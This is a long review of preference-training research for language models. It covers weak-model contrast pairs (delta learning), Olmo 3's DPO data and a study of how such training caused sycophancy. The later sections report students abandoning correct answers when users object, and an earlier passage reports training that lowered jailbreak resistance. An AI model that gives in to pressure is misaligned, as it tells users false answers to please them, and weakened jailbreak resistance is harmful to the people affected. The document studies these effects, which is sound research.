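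The next experiment paired answers that differed in general quality. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the team paired its answers with those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on those answers lowered it to 62.7. When the pairs were reversed, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, DPO lowered the score to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that it mattered which answer was labeled better.

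### Replacing the *Tulu 3* preference data

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the version of *Tulu 3* that has had SFT but no preference training. They kept the original prompts, apart from about 6,000 duplicates, and generated new answers with pairs of small models from the same family. Each dataset had 264,806 pairs. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation needed for the originals, and ranking them took none.

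The table shows the small models' own scores, followed by the student's scores before and after training. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and the last column is an average over 11 benchmarks.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.3 | 28.8 | 39.2 | 27.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 44.2 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
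| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8 | 54.5 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| Student before DPO | 12.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| DPO on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO on Llama 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
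| DPO on the original data | 32.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak dataset gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original. It scored 3.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 points lower on IFEval. These differences are small for single training runs, so the two datasets are best treated as tied. The tie is surprising because GPT-4o rated the quality of the original chosen answers at an average of 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 2.5 3B.

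The recipe also worked with a different student and with a different loss. The score of OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it was trained on its original preference data. When the team replaced DPO with SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, the Tulu student reached 62.4.

### Were the answers really weak?

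Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly higher than the student on average and twice as high on MATH, so the student's gain on MATH could come from learning from a model that is better at mathematics. IFEval is a clearer case of delta learning. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, well below the student's 71.3, yet its answers helped raise the student to 78.6.

The other two datasets provide cleaner evidence. The student gained 2.1 points on average from the answers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model that scored 11.4 points lower. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the student on GSM8K, but training the student to prefer its answers to those of Llama 3.2 1B raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in the slides *Research in the Wild* that imitation lowered the score, to 70.3% after SFT on the 3B model's answers and 46.4% after SFT on the 1B model's.

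Geng and colleagues read pairs of answers from their best dataset to see how they differed. Qwen 2.5 3B sometimes got a problem right that the smaller model got wrong. It also gave more detail on factual questions, or worked through the reasoning where the smaller model gave only the result. Its answers were shorter on average, at 709 tokens compared with 777. The team suspects this is because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If so, some of the training signal may simply teach the model not to repeat itself.

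Strong models also helped at earlier stages. The student's SFT data included answers from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had rewritten some of the prompts. The small Qwen and Llama models may also have learned from the outputs of larger models. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can work without a strong model, but not that the whole process can. A student without this background might gain less, because it would have fewer abilities for the pairs to strengthen.

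The larger model can also be worse in some respects. On three tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% on average and Qwen 2.5 1.5B resisted 71.1%. Labelling the larger model's answers as better was therefore the wrong way round for jailbreak resistance, and the student's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7% after training on these pairs. The original data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so Geng and colleagues think the prompts shared by the two datasets are partly responsible. After training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, the student still resisted 89.2%.

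### How large the gap needs to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which form 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair and trained the same student model on each dataset. To measure the quality gap within each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5 and subtracted the smaller model's average from the larger one's.

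The student's results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original *Tulu 3* data fitted the same curve, with a gap above that threshold. The two datasets may have tied because both had a large enough gap that widening it would not have helped.

The plateau may occur because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that pairs with a very large quality gap soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

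Small gaps between the two answers' scores cause a different problem. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this gap and trained a Llama 3 8B model on 5,000 pairs from each. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest with the largest gaps and lowest with the smallest, but the pairs with larger gaps may also have had better preferred answers. Training on pairs with small gaps can also make the model less likely to produce either answer.

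Two of the 21 Qwen datasets made the student worse than it was before DPO. Both used chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. The rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one dataset and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good answers less likely. That can't be the full explanation, since pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion-parameter one didn't make the student worse.

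Better chosen answers improved results, but made little further difference once the model writing them was about as good as the student. The one dataset with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by far the weakest model in that role, helped less than its gap would predict. With SFT, however, results kept improving as the answers got better, and only answers from models stronger than the student helped at all.

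DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model even beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. This seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating a strong model works at least as well as preference training, but their students were pretrained models that had not yet imitated strong answers. The Tulu student had already done so and may have had less to gain from more SFT.

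### Model size as a label

To check the size rule, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the answer pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, and it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so correcting the other fifth of the labels did not help.

The main difference was on AlpacaEval 2, where the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to favour long answers, and the benchmark corrects for length. Always choosing the larger model's answer does not directly reward length, but it can still favour longer answers if the larger model tends to write more.

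Ranking answers by model size still relies on outside information, because someone has to know that the larger model in a family is better, and people usually learn this from benchmarks. Size is also a less reliable guide across families, since a newer small model may beat an older large one.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no classification. Each example is a list of $d$ random numbers, $x$, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane $x$ lies. A unit vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane describes the correct rule. The student and the two teachers each have their own vector, and each is more accurate the closer its vector's direction is to that of $\theta^*$.

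The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, here called alignment and written $\alpha$. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses, and the model's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha$$

Suppose the student has an alignment of $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the better teacher $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and the worse one $\alpha_r = 0.3$. Their accuracies are then about 80%, 67% and 60%, so both teachers are less accurate than the student.

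Both teachers label each example. Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from examples where they disagree. On average, each step moves the student's vector in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors, scaled to length one. Because $\theta_c$ points more towards $\theta^*$ than $\theta_r$ does, their difference has a component in the direction of $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are.

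The student improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three vectors that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and so represent each model's errors. The first term is the useful signal. With the numbers above, it is

$$(0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$$

The factor 0.2 is the gap between the teachers, and 0.36 reflects how much the student still has to learn. If the student's alignment were 0.95, the second factor would be only about 0.1, and the signal would shrink to about 0.02.

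The second term, the noise, is harmful if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does, because moving towards the better teacher then reinforces those errors. It helps if the worse teacher shares more of them. If the teachers' errors point in random directions and there are many dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the student's, so the noise is small. With the same three alignments, its typical size is about 0.06 in 100 dimensions, nearly as large as the signal, but only 0.006 in 10,000. The paper's formula guarantees that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will help in more than about 3,000 dimensions.

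However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, the student's alignment in this example can reach at most 0.802, which raises its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. If training continues too long, the student keeps moving towards $\theta_c - \theta_r$ and its alignment approaches 0.15, which makes it worse than either teacher.

The student can improve much more if the two teachers make similar errors, because these cancel when one teacher's vector is subtracted from the other's. If the teachers' errors point in exactly the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's errors, the student can reach an alignment of 0.935 and an accuracy of about 88%. This could be one reason to take both teachers from the same model family, since they probably share many errors.

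Unlike the model in the theorem, a language model writes long answers instead of choosing between two labels, and its weights don't act as a single direction. The loss in the proof has no reference model and, unlike DPO, does not give less weight to pairs that the student already orders correctly. The theorem also predicts that a wider gap keeps helping, but the Qwen experiments showed a plateau. The errors of real models are not random, since many models learn from much the same text. The theorem explains how delta learning could work, but it cannot be used to predict how much a particular student will gain.

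### The case for better chosen answers

One month after Geng and colleagues, Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen answer largely determines the result of DPO. Both groups started from the same student, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so their papers can be compared quite directly.

Researchers used a reward model to rank five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, the student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% with low-quality chosen answers to 36.5% with the best ones. When the chosen answer was always the best, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5%, depending on which answer was rejected. But better chosen answers also widen the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen answers'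 quality.

In a further experiment, the team built datasets that held either the gap or the chosen answers' quality roughly constant. The table gives the student's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with gaps measured in reward-model points.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Better chosen answers | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3% | 28.4% |
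| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Chosen answers | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Chosen answers | 28.4% | 29.2% |

Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added about 1 point. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters as well as the gap.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by how good the answers were compared with the student's own. In Pan and colleagues' data, SFT on the best answers alone raised the student from 12.7% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The student evidently had a lot to learn from those answers, so they did not meet the first condition of the delta learning hypothesis. A student can learn by moving towards chosen answers that are much better than its own, but if they are no better, it can learn only from the contrast between chosen and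 rejected answers.

The two papers also agree that widening the gap eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been above the threshold that Geng and colleagues found, but the teams used different scales, so we can't tell. The choice of benchmark also matters, because an improvement of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would raise an average over 11 benchmarks by only 0.8 points. Geng and colleagues could easily have missed such an effect when they found that better writers brought little further gain.

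A student can score well above the model that wrote its chosen answers, so Pan and colleagues overstate their case when they call the quality of those answers a "knowledge ceiling". Geng and colleagues trained the same student on chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which itself scores 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and the student reached 36.1%. It reached 36.5% when Pan and colleagues paired their best answers with their worst, though they used only about a sixth as many prompts.

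The student that learned to write 81 headings from examples with two and three is a clear counterexample to Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO does not change the probability of a good answer missing from the data. The theorem would be true if training could adjust the probability of each answer separately. In a language model, all answers depend on the same weights, so training on some answers changes the probabilities of others.

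### Tests with reasoning models and stronger students

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning under stricter conditions in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. Every model that wrote answers performed worse than the student, Qwen3-8B, which avoids the problem with Qwen 2.5 3B and MATH. They built datasets from 7,473 GSM8K prompts and three pairs of models, such as Qwen3 4B (preferred) and Qwen3 1.7B (rejected). Training on the best single dataset raised the student's average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points.

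Training on all three datasets together did worse than training on the best one alone. The team therefore trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each dataset and then merged the three adapters. This raised the gain to 6.8 points. On tasks that required searching for information, the best single dataset added 3.0 points and merging four adapters added 7.3. SFT on the Qwen3 4B answers alone made the student worse at these tasks.

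Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They used two preference datasets to train Nemotron-8B. One paired answers from s1-7B with answers from s1-3B, without checking which were correct. The other paired correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. DPO improved Nemotron-8B about equally with both datasets. SFT on s1-7B's answers made it worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers helped.

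They then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. The student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but it improved steadily in science and coding, which were not in the training data. The experiment does not settle the dispute about chosen answers, because their quality and the gap between them and the rejected answers increased together.

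The team also built pairs from correct and incorrect solutions to the same 3,500 problems, all written by Nemotron-4B. Training the student to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The score also rose when the team reversed the pairs and trained the student to prefer incorrect solutions, which is harder to explain. All four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions gave scores between 71.9% and 73.0%.

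*Decomposing the Delta* concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That is possible, but if incorrect solutions also tend to contain worse reasoning, reversing the labels should have hurt performance. Some of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical text in general, regardless of which answer is labeled as better. Training on randomly ordered pairs would help test this. By contrast, the students in Geng and colleagues' experiments did get worse when the pairs were reversed.

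### When a single pair of models is not enough

The most serious challenge to the recipe came from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). They took the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, which has answers from many models and labels from an AI judge, and made a second version with answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, labelling the 4B model's answer as the better one. They then trained six student models on each version. The original data improved all six, by an average of 2.2 points over seven benchmarks. With the new data, three students improved and three got worse, for an average loss of 0.4 points.

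Other pairs did little better. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from five pairs of models changed it by between −0.9 and +0.7 points.

Curci and colleagues argue that a student can learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of which answer is better. Suppose that the larger model uses some stylistic feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that looks only at this feature can then pick out the chosen answer with an accuracy of

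$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a surface feature appears in 90% of the weak model's answers and 10% of the weaker model's, a model trained on these pairs can pick the preferred answer 90% of the time from that feature alone, guessing when both answers or neither has it. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because they reinforce the same shortcut. Using many models in both roles partly cancels such differences.

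The team found signs of such shortcuts. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6-billion-parameter model. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the chosen and rejected answers to mathematics problems by their formatting. The students also learned to rank the answers in the single-pair data much more accurately than those in the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve. The team did not retrain the students on data without the stylistic differences, so the evidence for the cause is indirect.

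When they drew the answers from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge, three of four students improved more than with the average single pair. Qwen2-1.5B, for example, gained 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 from the average single pair and 3.2 from the original data. This is consistent with Sun, Zhang and colleagues' finding that joint training did worse than the best single dataset, because an average pair is easier to beat than the best one.

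The experiments test the size rule more than weak answers, because many of the models that wrote the answers were far better than the students. Gemma 2 27B, for example, solves 81% of GSM8K problems, while none of the students solved more than 61% before training. Geng and colleagues had already found that pairs of very strong answers can make a student worse.

The results still conflict with the recipe's success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Differences in style may be part of the reason. The chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were on average shorter than the rejected ones, so the student could not succeed just by writing more. But the answers from Curci and colleagues' pairs of OLMo 2 models differed little in length, and those pairs also did poorly. A developer can't tell from model sizes alone whether a pair will work, and has to train a student on it to find out.

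## Olmo 3: contrasting a large and a small model's answers, and the sycophancy that followed

The Allen Institute for AI, which also made *Tulu 3*, had already used such a pair in a full-scale release. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the training. The institute also released the data and the model's weights after each stage, so other researchers could later check the effects of preference training.

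Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For DPO, the team built contrast pairs without a judge by adapting the rule that the larger model's answer counts as the better one. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, with about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote the rejected ones.

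### Olmo 3 Think: imitation hurt and contrast helped

The team used contrast pairs for Think because the *Tulu 3* method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time. Both Qwen3 models answered 200,000 prompts with their reasoning switched on. The team filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a flawed rejected answer may make the contrast more useful.

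To test whether the rejected answers mattered, Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter student after SFT and trained two copies of it further. One copy learned to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, and the other learned from the pairs through DPO. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

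| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Student after SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO on the contrast pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Imitation lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised it on seven. Qwen3 32B scored almost 13 points higher than the student on average, so the drop from imitating it is surprising. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen's answers were weaker than those the student had already imitated, most of which came from other strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Alternatively, switching to a different model's way of writing might disrupt a carefully tuned model, however good the other model is.

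The experiment shows that a student can gain from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers after imitation has stopped helping. It isn't strictly delta learning, because the chosen answers came from a clearly better model than the student.

DPO also widened the range of problems the student could solve. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO version solved more problems at least once than the SFT version did. The DPO version was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In single runs of 1,000 steps, the average reached 74.1 when training started from the DPO version and 71.9 when it started from the SFT version.

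### The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT and goes through a second round of SFT on direct answers. Its preference data have three parts:

- About 125,000 contrast pairs from the same two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning switched off.
- About 125,000 pairs with answers from a pool of models and GPT-4.1 as the judge.
- 10,000 pairs that continue a conversation of several turns and differ only in the last answer. The larger Qwen3 model or GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer, and the smaller Qwen3 model or GPT-3.5 wrote the rejected one.

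The team first created judged pairs by updating the *Tulu 3* method with a better judge and newer models, but the result was no better than with the old preference data for OLMo 2, the previous generation. They suspected that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they included answers from weak models in every set and always rejected the worst answer instead of a random lower-scoring one. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

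| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Old data for OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models in every set | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Contrast pairs only | 57.6 |
| Contrast pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other, but more than two-thirds of the mixture's average lead over contrast pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BigBenchHard. On this collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the model trained on the mixture scored 66.9 and the model trained on contrast pairs alone scored 49.5. On MATH, their scores were much closer, at 80.0 and 79.1.

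Both kinds of pair also favoured long answers. In a fifth of them, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model wrote more concisely and scored better after reinforcement learning. The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning capped the 7-billion-parameter model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit.

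More data did not always help. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, performance peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 contrast pairs, while AIME scores were still rising at that point. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores.

### Large gains in mathematics, with a strong teacher

The final Instruct models improved greatly in the DPO stage. The last column gives the scores of Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off, the mode it used to write the chosen answers. The larger student model was released as Olmo 3.1.

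| | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 27.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 57.5 |

Reinforcement learning then raised the smaller model's MATH score to 87.3 and the larger model's to 93.4. The size of the earlier gains from DPO is a change from *Tulu 3*, where preference pairs built for mathematics slightly lowered the average score.

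Some of the improvement may come from the model recovering an ability it already had. The 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 94.4 on MATH after SFT, when it could reason at length. The Instruct model was built from it but scored only 65.1 after learning to answer directly. DPO may have taught it to show more of its working again, which would also explain why the length limit lowered its mathematics scores.

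The recipe still uses a strong teacher. Before DPO, Qwen3 32B was better than the smaller student on every benchmark in the table, so that student may have learned mathematics from it. The larger student overtook Qwen3 32B on five of the six benchmarks, which imitation alone is unlikely to explain, but that student was no smaller than its teacher. A frontier model, GPT-4.1, also judged nearly half the pairs. Only the rejected answers came from a weak model. Developers save the cost of a judge for half the data and can run Qwen3 32B on their own computers, but they still depend on someone having trained it.

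### The two-turn test

A model trained on contrast pairs learns every consistent difference between the two models that wrote the answers, including differences nobody wanted. When Geng and colleagues read pairs from their best dataset, they found no single respect in which the larger model's answers were always better. A developer who always prefers the larger model's answer is therefore training on several differences at once, without knowing what all of them are.

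*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found one unwanted difference, sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. None of the benchmarks in Olmo 3's chat evaluation suite measures this.

In the sycophancy test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. The user then objects with one of 11 challenges, which range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Switching to a wrong option counts as sycophantic agreement, and the rate is an average over 1,000 questions and all 11 challenges. To keep ignorance from affecting the results, Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, which tend to be easy ones.

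When challenged, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct changed its answer 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO, and 33% after reinforcement learning. These rates are averages across challenges that varied widely in effect. After DPO, one challenge changed the answer 92% of the time and another never did.

To find the cause, the team trained the SFT version separately on the two main parts of the preference data. The judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21%. The contrast pairs alone gave 35% according to the main text, or 38.1% according to the appendix table, more than the full mixture did. Reversing the labels on the contrast pairs, so that the 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers counted as better, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were unchanged, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

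Reversing the labels is not a solution, however, because it also damages the model. Its accuracy on all of MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

The team then repeated the experiment on *Tulu 3*'s 8-billion-parameter model. DPO on the model's original preference data, which GPT-4o had rated, had lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the two Qwen3 models supplied new answers to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%, so the prompts did not cause the increase.

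Two features of the test make the rates harder to interpret. The model must reply with a single letter, so it cannot defend its answer or explain any doubt. Several challenges also tell the model to correct itself, so some of the rise could come from better instruction following, though the user would still receive a wrong answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of objection. DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often to vague objections, but not to six further challenges in which the user named a particular wrong option. The SFT version already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, and the DPO version did so 96.7% of the time.

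### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%, so the larger teacher gave in about 22 times as often. The student that learned from the larger teacher's answers gave in to more than 35%. The student also overshot its teacher in the experiment with bold headings.

A short calculation shows why this ratio should matter. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the teacher behind the chosen answers writes $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the teacher behind the rejected ones. Suppose somebody sees two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, without their labels. Either the first teacher wrote $y_1$ and the second wrote $y_2$, or it was the other way round. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen answer is

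$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

DPO fits a reward of this form, so it favours whatever the first teacher writes more often than the second, in proportion to the ratio of the two frequencies. A behaviour that is rare in both teachers can still get a high reward if the first produces it many times more often. The same ratio appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for the model with the lowest DPO loss.

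Blank and colleagues replace the probabilities with the teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement, $s_C$ and $s_R$. The reward for giving in is then roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, which is about 3.1 for the two Qwen3 models and 0 for two equally sycophantic teachers. This is an approximation, because the rates come from the two-turn test and the training data contain almost no such exchanges. The student would have to learn a general tendency from ordinary answers and apply it to a new situation.

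To test the prediction, the team had nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, and trained 15 more students on different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs.

| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
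| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3%, 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6%, 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9%, 26.3% | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The Llama row is good evidence that the ratio matters more than the chosen teacher's own rate. Llama 3.1 8B gave in almost half the time, but its partner also gave in so often that the student barely changed. Qwen3 14B gave in only 5.3% of the time, yet training on its answers nearly tripled the student's rate when the rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B.

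Qwen3 14B over 4B is an exception. The 14B model was slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, yet the student's sycophancy rate doubled. The overall fit also depends heavily on one model, because every log-ratio above 1 or below −1 involves Qwen3 0.6B. Without those six datasets, the rates in the paper's appendix give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2, so the ratio predicts the outcome poorly except for extreme pairs.

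### Other losses and plain imitation

Other losses have this effect too. Blank and colleagues trained the same student with six losses, including SimPO, that contrast good answers with bad ones as DPO does, and the rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%. Two of the highest figures are less reliable because those students often failed to give a readable answer.

SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. This fits the calculation above, since SFT doesn't push the model away from the teacher that wrote the rejected answers. The contrast that helped Olmo 3 in mathematics therefore also amplified the sycophancy.

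### No bad examples to remove

The team found no bad examples behind the sycophancy, so they couldn't fix it by deleting a few pairs. Only 4% of the pairs contain a multi-turn conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In all 11, both answers comply with a reasonable request, and the chosen answer does so better.

The data might still have taught agreement more generally, so Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each answer endorsed the user's opinion. About 6% of the chosen answers and a slightly higher share of the rejected ones endorsed it. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. To a reader, the data would seem to discourage sycophancy.

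Blank and colleagues next looked for the pairs that pushed the student's internal activity in the same direction as DPO had on the test questions. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing up to 60,000 did not lower the rate of sycophancy. They also trained on the 25,000 pairs that another method picked out as most likely to cause sycophancy. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the result was the same as with 25,000 random pairs.

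The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. The student's rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random contrast pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 33.0% with 100,000. Using very little data would therefore avoid most of the problem, but it would also shrink the benefits, because the student's ability to tell chosen answers from rejected ones grew along a similar curve.

Blank and colleagues name three limitations. Only the OLMo and Tülu families release enough of their data and intermediate versions for such a study, the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only one situation. Larger students may behave differently.

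### Traits that pass through a judge's choices

The teachers write the text in a contrast pair, so it may not be surprising that traces of their character remain in it. A judge only picks between answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through those choices alone. Their work belongs to a line of research on hidden traits in data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that such traits can reach a student through examples that seem unrelated to them.

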